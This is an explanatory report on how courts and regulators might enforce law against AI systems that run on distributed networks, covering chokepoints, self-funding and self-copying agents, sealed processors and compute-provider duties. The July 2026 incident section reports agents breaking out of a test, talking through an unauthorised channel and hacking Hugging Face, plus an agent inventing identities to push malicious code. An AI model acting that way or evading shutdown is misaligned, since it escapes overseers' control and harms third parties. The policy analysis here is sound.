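# Compute Regulation, Network Controls and Treaties as Means of Enforcing Law against AI Systems

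## Why might a court be unable to punish an AI system on a distributed network?

Compute regulation, network controls and treaties are proposed ways of enforcing the law against artificial intelligence (AI) systems that a court cannot reach directly. Compute regulation governs who may buy or rent the computing power that AI needs. Network controls apply to the systems that link many separately owned machines, and treaties bind states to help one another act. All three work by changing the AI system's surroundings. Interest in them comes from the worry that an AI system might one day run on machines scattered over many countries, pay for them with money that no court can seize, and keep operating despite a judge's orders.

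A trained AI model is a file of learned numbers, called *weights*, which anyone who has the file can copy. Training creates the weights, and *inference* is running the model to produce outputs. Both need *compute*, which means computing power and the specialised chips that supply it. When a model runs in one company's data centre, a court can order that company to stop it. A *distributed computing network* spreads the work over machines with different owners, often in different countries. Each owner is called a *node operator*. Some of these networks are *permissionless*, meaning that anyone may join, supply machines or pay to use them without proving who they are.

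A court may similarly be unable to seize cryptocurrency, which moves only when someone signs the transfer with a secret number called the private key. A court can order an exchange to hand over coins it holds for a customer, but if the owner keeps the key (self-custody), there is no intermediary to order.

*Legal Personhood*, by Kurki, describes the common understanding of a legal person as a being that holds rights, duties or both. An entity's *legal personality* is the set it holds. For example, an adult and a company can both sue and be sued, but only the adult can vote, and a child cannot. The law gives little guidance beyond such familiar cases. *Three Prong Bundle Theory*, Stephen Martin's paper on how American courts might treat AI, quotes the former judge Katherine Forrest as saying that United States law has never had a single definition of a person. Martin uses the term *digital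 mind* for an AI system considered as a possible holder of rights and duties. The term does not imply that the system is conscious.

No legal system today treats an AI system as a person. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (Alexander, Simon and Pinard, 2025) reviews tort law, copyright and AI safety law and finds that AI systems are legal objects wherever the law has ruled on the matter. Some American states have explicitly ruled out AI personhood by statute. Idaho's 2022 law, reprinted in *Idaho Legislation*, denies personhood to artificial intelligence, nonhuman animals, environmental elements and inanimate objects. According to *Can AI Be Conscious in Ohio*, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee have since passed similar laws, and legislators in eight other states have introduced bills. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) criticises such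 laws as premature and too categorical. For now, any rights a digital mind could claim are hypothetical.

### A judgment for $100

Martin posed the problem in 2025 with a hypothetical libel case. A court has granted a digital mind a legal personality that includes the right to speak freely. The court is satisfied that the digital mind understands this right and the duties that come with it, including the duty not to libel anyone. The digital mind runs on a distributed cloud network such as Akash, perhaps from an open-source model, and holds all its assets in self-custodied cryptocurrency. It later starts to libel someone, fully aware of its duty not to. The victim sues and wins $100 in damages, but the digital mind does not pay and keeps publishing the libel.

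The court has few good options. Officers would need the private key to collect the money, and they cannot work it out from the public record of transactions. To silence the digital mind, they would have to identify the node operators and then persuade, trick or compel them one after another, in countries where the court's order may have no legal force. A concerted international operation might succeed, but no government would mount one over a hundred dollars. A great deal of ordinary law consists of claims about that size, so a legal system that could act only against catastrophes would be failing to do most of its work.

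Martin calls this the *enforcement gap*, in which an entity can understand its legal duties but no court can impose a consequence when it breaks them. In his account, courts have not had to consider the gap before because they could reach the persons they dealt with. A human has a body, while a company has bank accounts and premises and acts through humans whom a court can fine or jail. A digital mind would be able to act alone, as a human can, but it would have no body, and on some kinds of network it would also have no property that a court could seize.

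How close this is to reality is debatable. Martin cites AIXBT, an AI agent with an account on X, as an early system that could hold and send cryptocurrency, but concedes that agents of that generation still needed some human help. He expected that open-source models would be able to hold their own funds and pay for their own hosting within a few years.

### Adding a third part to the test of personhood

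Martin's answer starts from bundle theory, a legal theory that treats a legal personality as a bundle of rights and duties. A right and a duty are tied together when nobody can claim the right without taking on the duty. For example, a person who may sue others must also answer when others sue. Martin's *Legal Personhood—Bundle Theory* (2025) stresses that breaking the duty does not forfeit the right. A libeller keeps the right to speak but faces a penalty, so the arrangement works only if breaking the duty is actually penalised.

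In Martin's *Formalizing Rights and Duties for Legal Personhood* (2025) the older, two-part theory becomes a sequence of four questions, two about rights and two about duties. Martin's *Legal Personhood—Three Prong Bundle Theory* (2025) adds a fifth, about consequences. A court would take them in this order:

1. Can the entity come to understand the right that it claims?
2. Can it exercise the right of its own accord?
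3. Can it come to understand the duties that go with the right?
4. Can it keep to those duties?
5. If it breaks them, can the court or the police impose the appropriate consequences on it?

"Can" means throughout that some series of physically possible and legal actions would bring the result about. The entity has to prove its own capacities. Otherwise, as Martin remarks, the law would have to let every chicken and cow buy a shotgun until someone showed that it could never understand the right to bear arms.

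The first four questions have a basis in established law. The first two come from *Cruzan v. Director of Missouri Department of Health*, a case about a comatose patient on life support. There, the United States Supreme Court distinguished a competent person's right to refuse treatment from an incompetent person's by the ability to make an informed and voluntary choice. The third draws on *Dusky v. United States*, which made fitness for trial depend on whether the accused can consult a lawyer with a reasonable degree of rational understanding. The required level of understanding is low. A contract, for example, binds an adult who did not fully understand its terms, provided that she could have taken advice and worked them out. The fourth question excludes duties that nobody could perform, such as a promise to jump ten thousand feet.

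The digital mind in the libel case passes the first four and fails the fifth, so under the three-part test it could not have claimed a personality with the right to free speech. However, it would still be on the network and publishing. The third part of the test stops courts from granting rights where they cannot enforce the matching duties, but it does nothing for the victim and does not close the enforcement gap.

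Martin bases the third part of the test on two New York cases about animals. In *People ex rel. Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Lavery* (2014), decided by the New York Appellate Division, an animal-rights organisation sought a writ of habeas corpus, the procedure by which a prisoner challenges a detention, for a chimpanzee named Tommy. The court refused, holding that chimpanzees cannot bear legal duties or "be held legally accountable for their actions", and that it would therefore be inappropriate to give them the rights that humans have. In *Matter of Nonhuman Rights Project, Inc. v Breheny* (2022), the New York Court of Appeals rejected the same organisation's petition for Happy, an elephant in the Bronx Zoo, and repeated the point about accountability. Martin takes "accountable" to include being subject to consequences, and presents the third part of the test as making an existing requirement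 explicit.

The opinions support that reading less than he suggests. The judges meant that an animal has no duties to break, which belongs to the second part of the test. They cannot have meant that the animals were out of a sheriff's reach, because the cases challenged the confinement of Tommy on his owners' property and of Happy in the zoo where she had spent 45 years. *Breheny* also rests mainly on a different ground, that habeas corpus protects humans because they are human, regardless of a species' intelligence or autonomy.

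A passage about companies supports Martin's argument better. The New York Court of Appeals observed that companies, though persons for some purposes, cannot be taken into custody, and that courts have not recognised in them the liberty interest that habeas corpus protects. The law can do less to companies, and they also have fewer rights, which is roughly the pattern Martin wants courts to generalise. The parallel is loose, because an entity that nobody can lock up does not need a right to release.

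The link between rights and duties is itself disputed. In *A New York Appellate Court Takes a First Swing at Chimpanzee Personhood*, Steven Wise, a lawyer for the Nonhuman Rights Project, attacked the *Lavery* decision for making personhood depend, without precedent, on the ability to bear duties. Infants are the obvious difficulty because, as Martin accepts, they have rights but no duties. The New York Appellate Division answered in a footnote that human beings collectively can bear legal responsibility even if some individuals cannot. This reasoning covers infants because of their species, so it doesn't work for a test based on each entity's own capacities. Martin's framework therefore needs an exception for infants if it is to reproduce the results of past cases, as he intends.

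### Three types of consequence

Martin sorts legal consequences into three informal types. *Damages-based* consequences take assets away. *Requirement-based* consequences order an entity to do something or stop doing it, usually by injunction. *Restraint-based* consequences confine, suspend or destroy the entity, and range from probation and house arrest to imprisonment, execution and, for a digital mind, deletion.

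An injunction, which seems the natural remedy for a continuing libel, depends on a penalty for disobedience, and that penalty always involves either taking assets or restraining the offender. When Donald Trump breached a gag order, the court fined him $9,000. When Kim Davis, a county clerk in Kentucky, defied an order to issue marriage licences, she spent five days in jail. A court can therefore enforce an injunction against a digital mind only if it can already take the digital mind's assets or restrain it. A digital mind might obey the order voluntarily, as most people do without thinking about jail, in which case the court would not need to enforce it.

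Damages are easier to secure than restraint. A digital mind could keep money in a bank or in escrow, or carry insurance, and a court could make this a condition of exercising certain rights. The police can seize a single server or a robot body, but this achieves little if the system has already sent its weights elsewhere, so Martin would also want safeguards against copying. If a system is spread over a global network that the police can neither censor nor compel, they cannot restrain it at all.

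He writes that new police technology might one day make it possible to restrain digital minds on distributed networks, and that "international treaties or the regulation of distributed computing networks (or compute itself)" could do the same. He mentions treaties and regulation in one sentence and does not say what they would contain.

Under the three-part test, whatever makes a digital mind easier to punish also strengthens its claim to rights. Martin suggests that a language model confined to one server and unable to copy itself might claim a fairly broad legal personality. If an upgrade let it move onto a distributed network, a court would have to reconsider that claim and might narrow its legal personality. A digital mind could also move to a single machine to claim broader personality, if it could prove that it had left no copies behind. One reader of Martin's posts observed that being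 punishable is itself valuable because it makes an entity safer to deal with, and that AI systems might build the means of their own punishment for that reason.

Compute regulation would change the legal status of every digital mind at once, even if the minds themselves stayed the same. Oddly, a digital mind in Ohio could gain a right to free speech because chip exporters began checking their customers, then lose it when a distant government withdrew from a treaty. Legal status has depended on politics before, but seldom on other countries' administrative capacity.

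People who want AI systems under control and without rights will not welcome the connection Martin makes between bringing them within the law's reach and granting them personhood. *The Rights Monster* (Hoel and Aguirre, 2026) argues that almost any rights for AI start a slide towards human disempowerment, and recommends that AI systems be registered and controlled by natural persons. Martin's test is a proposal to courts and binds no one, so a legislature could bring digital minds within the law's reach and still refuse them personhood, which Idaho already refuses them.

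If rights did follow, they would affect which restraints a court could use. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (Alexander and Simon, 2026) asks whether American law could still require an off-switch for hypothetical future systems with the fundamental rights of natural persons. It concludes that the law could do so in almost every case that matters for safety, as long as the switch suspends the system reversibly and preserves its weights and state. Permanent deletion would be harder to justify. Martin groups suspension and deletion together, but if a digital mind had rights, lawyers might argue mainly about the difference between them.

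### A difference of kind or of degree?

Human beings escape judgments too. Some fugitives live out their lives abroad and some debtors never have the money to pay, but no court concludes that they have stopped being persons. A case Martin himself cites for the duties part of the test strengthens this objection. In *Johnson v. Johnson*, a contract case, the court held that a person's financial inability to pay does not discharge the duty to pay. If a debtor who cannot pay keeps both her duties and her personhood, it is not obvious why a digital mind should lose either because a court cannot reach its wallet.

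Martin would reply that imposing consequences on a human being is always feasible in principle. This is too optimistic about legal practice, but it is partly right, because the law's sanctions against a human back one another up. A man who hides his coins can be jailed until he produces the key, and one who has no money today may have wages next year. A fugitive has to be somewhere, and needs food, papers and eventually a doctor. Against the digital mind in the libel case, seizure, restraint and the injunction all fail at once. Waiting does not obviously help either, since a system that can copy itself to new machines does not age or tire of hiding.

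Martin's own definition, however, weakens the case for a difference of kind. The fifth question is whether *any* series of physically possible and legal actions would let the authorities impose the consequence. For a digital mind on a distributed network, there very probably is one. Every machine on the network has an owner, and the private key has to be in some machine's memory whenever the digital mind uses it. With enough money and enough friendly governments, investigators could work through the machines. The digital mind would therefore pass the test if it were read literally. But when Martin asks whether each minor offence should now set off an international crackdown on distributed compute, he is objecting to the cost, and the third part of the test makes sense only as a question about what enforcement a state could realistically afford.

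The difference is therefore one of degree, though possibly a very large one. A state that would ignore a hundred-dollar libel might spend heavily to stop a system that was attacking hospitals. Regulation then has to lower the cost of reaching a system, so that enforcement becomes worthwhile for more kinds of offence, which is a more modest job than abolishing a special class of beings beyond the law's reach.

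### Punishing the people behind the system

A simpler response is to pursue whoever built or deployed the AI instead of the AI itself. Existing law already works this way. When an object causes harm, Alexander and colleagues explain, the law traces responsibility to a person, such as a dog's owner or a defective product's manufacturer. Strict liability, under which a defendant is liable without having been at fault, covers many cases where foresight or causation is hard to prove. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a case about a self-driving car, nobody proposed to blame the car, and the question was how to divide blame between the driver and the company. Since January 2026, a defendant in California who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the AI caused the harm autonomously, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026).

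This seems adequate for the AI systems in commercial use today, and Alexander and colleagues think that treating current systems as persons would strain the law more than treating them as objects does. It works because there is a solvent company to hold liable. Martin asks what happens when there is no such company, either because a court has fined the developer into bankruptcy or because nobody knows who released the system. If the bankrupt developer cannot recall or delete the system, the fines change nothing and the libel continues.

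One reply to Martin is that the second case is just an unsolved crime, like an anonymous computer virus. On this view, an AI system that guards a bitcoin no more owns it than a lake owns a suitcase of cash dropped into it, and whether anyone can get the money out does not depend on rights. Martin answers that a lake cannot decide to return the suitcase, and a virus cannot promise to compensate its victims if it loses in court. An AI agent could do both, so letting victims sue it might get some of them paid.

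Martin is right that a lawsuit gives a willing digital mind a procedure for paying what it owes, but the reply is right that a lawsuit against an unwilling one produces another unpaid judgment. A court can also act against something without calling it a person. American courts have long heard suits *in rem*, which proceed against a thing when its owner is absent or unknown, as in *United States v. 422 Casks of Wine* (1828). This gives the court power over the casks without treating them as responsible for anything. The procedure would in principle work well for an ownerless AI system, but the system must be within the court's jurisdiction, and every other remedy fails on the same requirement. The enforcement gap would therefore exist even if no AI system ever became a person.

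AI personhood could make matters worse by shielding the humans who would otherwise have to compensate victims. Legal Theory Blog's *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities* (2026) summarises a paper by Claudio Zucca that treats AI personhood as a grant of limited liability. Since AI entities cost almost nothing to create, owners could divide their business among many of them, each with very little capital. Many would run on the same model, so one defect could cause harm through all of them at once, and the model's developer would bear only a small fraction of the cost.

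Delaware may soon provide a test. The Delaware House of Representatives' *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June, would create an "artificial intelligence company" that an AI agent could run with no directors or employees. Its supporters argue in Fortune (2026) that a recognised legal identity creates a "defined target" for damages. According to Fasken's *AI In The Boardroom E5* (2026), each company would need minimum capital and a detailed log of its activities, and its owner would have limited liability unless the owner left it short of capital or used it for fraud or wilful lawbreaking. Critics ask who pays when the damage exceeds the capital. They also point out that much of the deterrence in business comes from people's fear of losing their jobs, reputations or liberty, and an AI-run company might have no such people. The bill awaits the legislature's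 return in January 2027.

A company of this kind would at least have a registered owner and money in a known place. The system in Martin's example has neither. If its developer is bankrupt, missing or unable to stop it, a court can reach only the people who supply the machines and connections that keep it running.

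## What keeps a distributed AI system running, and who can interrupt it?

Even an AI system that nobody owns depends on the people who store its weights, own the chips it runs on, pay for the electricity, carry its traffic and accept its money. A *chokepoint* is any person, company or device that the system depends on and that the law can compel.

An AI system's owner may be impossible to find. Hu and Rong stress in *Is Decentralized AI Governable?* (2026) that even a known owner may be unable to change or stop the system. In *Sovereign Agents* (2026), they argue that this resistance to control comes from the infrastructure on which an AI agent runs. If so, a law that changes the infrastructure could remove the resistance without changing the agent.

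| What the system needs | Whom the law could compel | What limits the order |
|---|---|---|
| Stored weights | A website or company that hosts the file | Anyone with another copy can put it back online |
| Chips | A data centre, cloud company or node operator | The system may move to another machine |
| Electricity | A power company or landlord | Cutting the supply stops everything else in the building |
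| A network connection | An internet provider or domain registrar | The machine may have a second connection |
| Money | An exchange, a stablecoin issuer or a supplier that takes payment | Coins such as bitcoin have no issuer who could freeze them |
| Accounts on other services | A social network or marketplace | The system may manage without that service |

The entry on money qualifies the libel case a little. A stablecoin is a cryptocurrency whose issuer keeps its price level with a currency such as the dollar, and the issuer can usually freeze coins even when the owner holds the private key. A digital mind that saved in stablecoins would therefore be easier to penalise than one that saved in bitcoin. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (Hu and Fangting, 2026) is a work of speculative design about agents whose owners have died. Hu and Fangting expect control to move to points at the edge of the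 blockchain, such as the issuer, because nobody can halt the blockchain itself.

Weights are the weakest chokepoint once a developer has published them. Altered versions appear within days of a release, as Hu and Rong note, and nobody can recall them. A court can order one website to delete the file, but the file fits on an ordinary disk, which needs no chips, power or connection while in storage. A system can therefore stop everywhere and start again later. Hu and Fangting describe an agent that freezes when its wallet is empty and resumes when anybody refills it, possibly decades later. Taking away a system's chips, power or money interrupts it, but only destroying every stored copy would end it permanently.

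### How large a machine does a model need?

Chips are a better chokepoint because a large model needs so much fast memory. A language model produces text one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chips read the weights again for each token, and reading them from a disk every time would be far too slow, so the weights have to sit in memory attached to the chips.

The memory needed to hold a model's weights is the number of parameters (the learned numbers in the weights file) multiplied by the bits used to store each one. A model with a trillion parameters stored at 4 bits each takes up 4 trillion bits, which is 500 gigabytes (GB) at 8 bits to the byte. Many data-centre chips have 80 GB of memory, so the model needs at least seven. The usual server has eight, which gives 640 GB and leaves 140 GB for the working record of whatever the model is doing. At 16 bits per parameter, the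 same model would need 2,000 GB and several servers. Developers reach 4 bits by rounding the parameters, which is called *quantisation* and makes the model somewhat less accurate.

A server of this kind costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and can draw around ten kilowatts. Its owner is usually a company with premises, staff and a power contract, and courts already have ways to enforce the law against companies.

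This does not apply to smaller models. A model with 27 billion parameters needs only 13.5 GB of memory if each parameter is stored in 4 bits, and Hu and Rong describe one running on a Mac Mini, a small desktop computer. Nobody rents out that computer or keeps customer records for it, and from outside the house it looks like any other. Hu and Rong expect hardware requirements to keep falling as developers improve quantisation, design more efficient models and train small models on the outputs of large ones (distillation).

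Their example shows the direction of the change but not its speed, for which a rough comparison gives a lower limit. OpenAI's GPT-3, a leading model in 2020, had 175 billion parameters and needed 350 GB at 16 bits each. A 27-billion-parameter model of 2026 is far more capable and needs about one twenty-sixth of the memory. The memory needed therefore halved nearly five times in six years, or about once every fifteen months. At that pace, a model with abilities that take 500 GB today would fit on a 16 GB home computer in a little over six years. The real pace must be faster, because this calculation ignores how much better the smaller model is.

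Control over large servers would therefore cover the most capable models at any given time, but any particular ability would stay covered for only some years. The digital mind in Martin's libel case could probably already do its work from a desktop computer. An attack on a hospital network might need a much stronger model, so server controls are most useful against the offences that states would be willing to spend money to prevent.

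### Whole copies, split models and hosted models

A distributed AI system can take three quite different forms, and an order that stops one may do nothing to another.

The simplest distributed AI system is a set of complete copies of the model. Each machine holds all the weights and can work alone, so seizing one leaves the rest running. Enforcers have to find nearly all the copies faster than new ones start. It helps them that each copy needs a machine big enough for the entire model. If the model needs an eight-chip server, they have a limited number of places to look.

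Splitting a language model over several machines avoids the need for a big server. The model consists of layers, each of which works on the output of the one before, so eight people could each hold an eighth of the layers on a modest computer and pass the intermediate results along. This is slow because the model cannot begin the next token until the current one has gone through all eight machines. If each step over the public internet takes 50 milliseconds, a token takes 400 milliseconds and a reply of 1,000 tokens takes almost seven minutes, not counting calculation time. Inside a single server, the same transfers take a tiny fraction of a second.

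Splitting individual layers across machines makes this much worse, because the machines must combine their results at every layer. With 60 layers and two exchanges in each, a single token would take six seconds. Operators can keep all the machines busy by handling many requests at once, which restores total output but does not speed up any one request. An agent taking hundreds of steps, each depending on the last, would still be slow.

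A model split across several machines stops when one of them goes offline, and it stays down until a replacement has loaded the missing layers. If each of eight machines is online 95% of the time, independently of the others, all eight are online together only 66% of the time. An enforcer can also interrupt the model by removing a single machine. Spare machines for each part reduce the risk, but they add cost and more operators whom a court could compel. Splitting the model does complicate legal action, since each operator can truthfully deny having the whole model.

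Training a model over the public internet is further along than running one. Hu and Rong cite INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model given further training on a network of machines that anyone could join without permission, and Covenant-72B, trained from scratch by participants who did not need to trust one another. Training copes better with delay because machines can work for long stretches between exchanges. Both projects weaken the assumption that only a company with its own data centre can produce a large model, but neither shows that a model split across machines would run fast enough to be useful.

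In the third arrangement, the agent is a fairly small program, often called a *harness*, that stores instructions and memories, operates tools and sends requests to a model whose weights stay on a company's servers. The harness can run on almost any computer and move to another within minutes. But the company can close the agent's account, and it can read the requests, so it may notice what the agent is doing. In mid-2026 the United States Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. The government had to address that order to only one company.

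A hosted model is a strong chokepoint only when the agent has no adequate substitute. This advantage disappears if many companies sell access to the same published weights. Hu and Long (2026), in *Afterlife Delegation Protocol*, point out that some services already sell access to such models for cryptocurrency, without requiring an account. An agent that lost one supplier could switch to another. Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, an essay on AI agents that nobody controls, predicts that groups of agents will mix models from different developers and spread across dozens of cloud companies.

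### What sealed processors change

A *trusted execution environment* may also hinder investigators who search a network's machines for a private key. This is a sealed part of a processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot read or alter. The processor encrypts these contents with a key that never leaves the chip. It can also sign a statement identifying the program that is running, so a remote customer can check the program before sending it secret data. Cloud companies adopted the technology for legitimate uses, such as letting a hospital process patient records on a rented computer.

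An agent inside such an environment can create its own private key there. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) describes how this arrangement hides both the key and the agent's workings from the hardware's owner. Police who seized the right machine would still be unable to use the key. The operator may also not know which of several sealed programs belongs to the agent, so it could be impossible to comply with a court order to stop only that program.

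But the operator can still turn the machine off, since the seal protects only its secrets, not its power or connection. In Martin's terms, the seal is a serious obstacle to damages and a much smaller one to restraint. Restraint can even get in the way of damages. If the only copy of the key is in the processor that the police unplug, the money may become unspendable for everyone, including the victim. A designer who wanted the agent to survive would keep the key on several machines, though this would give investigators more places to look for it.

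An agent that combines sealed processors, a permissionless network, its own wallet and unalterable instructions has no single switch that stops it everywhere, but each operator can still shut off the machine they run. Hu and Rong describe such an agent as having, in effect, no kill switch, which is too strong.

### Agents that pay their own way

Finding the operators matters less if the agent can always hire new ones. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine this possibility. They define a self-sovereign agent as a lasting AI system that obtains and spends the resources it needs, and that plans and acts without continuing human involvement. They set out four levels:

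1. At Level 1 the agent can use tools and carry out long tasks, but a human sponsor provides its accounts and computing. Revoking them stops it.
2. At Level 2 it controls its own money and earns enough to cover its costs. It still depends on one host or account, so shutting that down disables it however much money it has.
3. At Level 3 it can rent new machines, transfer its memory and keys, and resume there. It then survives as a line of copies, any of which is dispensable.
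4. At Level 4 it can also test and adopt changes to its own code and methods, so it keeps working when platforms change their rules or defences.

To reach Level 2, a system must have expected revenue over some period that at least equals its operating cost, including running the model, outside tools, server rental, transaction fees and waste from failed attempts. Reaching Level 3 requires new copies to start faster than enforcers remove old ones.

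Shared funds can also give enforcers a way to interrupt all the copies of an agent at once. Qu and colleagues consider agents with separate wallets, agents that share one wallet with their developer, and agents that keep some money and pay the rest to the developer as a kind of tax. They expect the arrangements that pay the developer to appear first, because developers want the income. With a shared wallet, the developer can cut off all the agents by withdrawing the funds, so a court that can reach the developer can act against the agents through it. With separate wallets, the developer earns nothing from the agents and cannot cut them off this way.

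The revenue condition has been the harder one to meet. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 benchmark built from real freelance projects, on which leading agents succeeded only 2.5% of the time. They also mention an agent that published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, and the model MiniMax M2.5, whose developer reports running costs of about a dollar an hour. At that rate, an agent earning $200 a week would spend about $168 on running the model and have about $32 left for tools, fees and mistakes. An eight-chip server at, say, $2 per chip per hour would cost $2,688 a week. It could serve many agents at once, but covering its cost would take the earnings of about fourteen such agents.

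The benchmark result predates the models of 2026 and now understates what agents can do. Earnings also depend on prices, and Hyperdimensional expects competition between agents to push the price of honest online work down towards the cost of running them, which would leave little money for new copies. Both works warn that crime may pay better. An agent that ran on computers it had broken into would pay no rent, so the revenue condition limits lawful agents more tightly than unlawful ones.

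### How fast would enforcers have to work?

The *takedown rate* is the rate at which enforcers remove running copies. If it is lower than the rate at which new copies start, the population grows. Suppose each copy starts an average of 0.10 new copies a day and enforcers remove 5% of running copies daily. The population then grows by 0.05 per copy per day and doubles about every 14 days (ln 2 / 0.05 ≈ 14). If enforcers instead remove 15% daily, the population shrinks at the same rate and halves about every 14 days.

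An average copy lasts 20 days at a removal rate of 0.05 per day, and under a week at 0.15. To keep the number of copies steady when the start rate is 0.10, enforcers must find and stop the average copy within ten days of its launch. If it took three weeks to get an order against each host, the number of copies would grow even if every host obeyed immediately.

Removing every copy could also be expensive. Starting from 1,000 copies, with 0.15 removals and 0.10 starts per copy per day, enforcers would need about 20 weeks to get down to the last copy. They would remove around 3,000 copies in that time, because 2,000 new ones would have started. At $500 per removal, the campaign would cost $1.5 million, which only a serious offence would justify.

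The calculation assumes that every copy is equally easy to remove, which is unlikely. Cooperative hosts would act first, leaving the copies that are harder to remove. Some might run in a *haven*, a jurisdiction that will not or cannot enforce another state's orders. If nobody removed copies there and new ones started at the same rate as in the calculation, that group would double every week, regardless of removals elsewhere. The average takedown rate can therefore look good while the copies in the haven keep multiplying.

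Enforcers can also reduce the start rate, because every new copy needs a machine and usually a payment. If suppliers turned away enough unidentified customers to cut starts from 0.10 to 0.04, the original removal rate of 0.05 would slowly shrink the population, halving it about every ten weeks, even if enforcers found running copies no faster. Qu and colleagues reply to arguments for central control that it affects how common such agents are but cannot rule them out. But most law enforcement can accept making something rare without eliminating it.

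### Spore.fun

The nearest thing to a trial of these ideas is Spore.fun, an experiment that Marvin Tong and the company Phala Network launched in December 2024. Each agent ran in a trusted execution environment, issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on X and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a total market value of $500,000 could produce offspring, with random changes to settings such as how often they posted. An agent that missed this threshold within a set time, for example 14 days, was supposed to destroy itself.

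The agents reproduced as their designers intended. Hu and Rong count two agents in the second generation, six in the third, four in the fourth and one in the fifth. By 18 May 2025, however, only the original was still running, although no government had intervened. Automated traders watched the wallets that funded each launch and immediately bought up the new tokens, which drove away ordinary buyers and left the young agents without money. The developers repeatedly had to write patches to protect them, so the agents were less independent than the publicity suggested.

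The agents also depended on parties outside the sealed processors. X limited how often they could post, required a verified phone number for developer access and could suspend them as inauthentic accounts. Domain registrars and the venues that traded the tokens had similar power, and the developers kept a kill switch. The now-defunct agents needed publicity to earn anything, so they are weak evidence about a system built to hide. But they suggest that an agent's source of income is likely to be a chokepoint, even when its computing is well protected.

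The survivor poses a harder problem for enforcers. It held about $114,000, enough to pay for thirteen years of operation at a dollar an hour. An agent with one lucky success or a generous donor can go a long time without meeting the revenue condition again.

### The July 2026 incident

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI had set the agents difficult hacking exercises with some of the usual safeguards reduced. *From chatbots to hackers* (Sharma, 2026) dates the beginning to May, when agents that were supposed to work separately found that they could leave one another messages in a shared software store. They also found a way onto the internet. On 10 and 11 July the agents reached Hugging Face, where they ran code on dozens of servers and gained full control of one. They were looking for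 information that would help them complete the exercises.

An independent investigation by METR, a research institute that evaluates AI systems, found that roughly 700 agents attacked Hugging Face over six days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). About 1,200 agents had used the unauthorised message board, exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company's own AI-assisted monitoring first detected the attack, and that the log of the attackers' actions contained more than 17,000 events.

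Although there were many of these agents, they were easy to stop in principle because their weights stayed on OpenAI's machines throughout. As Hyperdimensional notes, they did not copy themselves or look for other computing power, and someone could ultimately have unplugged the machines. In Qu and colleagues' terms, they were still at Level 1, with OpenAI as the sponsor.

The delay is more worrying. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July and that OpenAI detected unusual activity on 19 July, more than a week after the agents had reached Hugging Face. OpenAI had complete physical and legal control of the system, but this was no use during that week because the company did not know it needed to act. The same problem would limit a court order to a cloud company that knows less about its customers.

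Similar cases followed, and they were also limited. Sharma reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and at first found three incidents in which its models had entered other organisations' systems, but no deliberate attempt to escape or copy themselves elsewhere. In tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, agents took unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. One agent invented online identities to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused.

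Critics thought the reaction to the OpenAI incident was overblown. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the Associated Press that stories about dangerous models also help OpenAI raise money (ABC News, *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control*, 2026). Rumman Chowdhury, a former United States science envoy for AI, stressed in the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI bot's rogue attack rattles industry leaders, policymakers and consumers* that even the most sophisticated agent does nothing until a human gives it an objective. This is a fair point about blame, but people could still struggle to control an agent after instructing it. A single instruction with a distant enough goal may be enough to make an agent protect its computing power, since losing it would hinder almost any goal. Hyperdimensional adds that some well-funded people say they intend to release self-sovereign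 agents.

On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the AI industry to slow down (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic chief Dario Amodei says AI industry needs to slow down*, 2026). He warned that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the internet with a persistent *botnet*, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. Security experts doubted that this was feasible (Sabin, *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet*, 2026). IBTimes UK mentions the objections that the internet is too fragmented and that an AI botnet would need too many resources.

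The memory figures partly support the second objection. Most hijacked devices would be home computers, phones and routers, which cannot hold a 500 GB model in memory. They could still carry out instructions from a model running elsewhere, so a large botnet might need only a modest number of powerful servers to run the model. Those servers would be the ones worth finding, and nearly all of them would belong to companies that had rented them out without knowing the purpose or had lost control of them. Most of those companies would switch the servers off without waiting for a court order if they were told which ones were involved.

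## Can companies that run AI or rent out computing power be made to switch a system off?

A cloud company controls every server it rents out, but it usually has no duty to verify who its customers are or find out what they are running. Governments already require banks to identify their customers, keep records and block suspicious payments, and require airlines to check who their passengers are and refuse to carry some of them. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes similar duties for compute providers, meaning the companies that own data centres, whether they rent out the chips or use them in-house.

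The case for enforcing the law through computing providers rests largely on how few companies have data centres big enough for the most advanced models. There are far fewer of them than there are banks, and each typically serves many AI developers, so a regulator can work through a small number of providers. A provider can also cut off one customer without affecting the others, which makes this approach more precise than an export ban on chips.

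Heim and colleagues give providers four roles. As *securers*, they protect stored weights from theft. As *record keepers*, they note who rented which machines and for how long. As *verifiers*, they confirm their customers' identities and, roughly, what the machines are doing. This includes the *know-your-customer check*, a duty to establish who the customer is and who controls them. As *enforcers*, they restrict or end a customer's access.

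Providers already keep customers' names, card details, network addresses and hours of use to send bills and catch fraud, and they routinely close accounts. But Heim and colleagues think providers' current security would stop only opportunists, not government-backed hackers.

An order to stop a particular model is much harder to carry out than an order to close an account. Heim and colleagues call account closures highly feasible, but say that a provider cannot currently stop one model everywhere it runs without looking at customers' code or data. The provider can observe power use and network traffic from outside, and researchers have used similar measurements to tell ten types of AI model apart with 95% accuracy.

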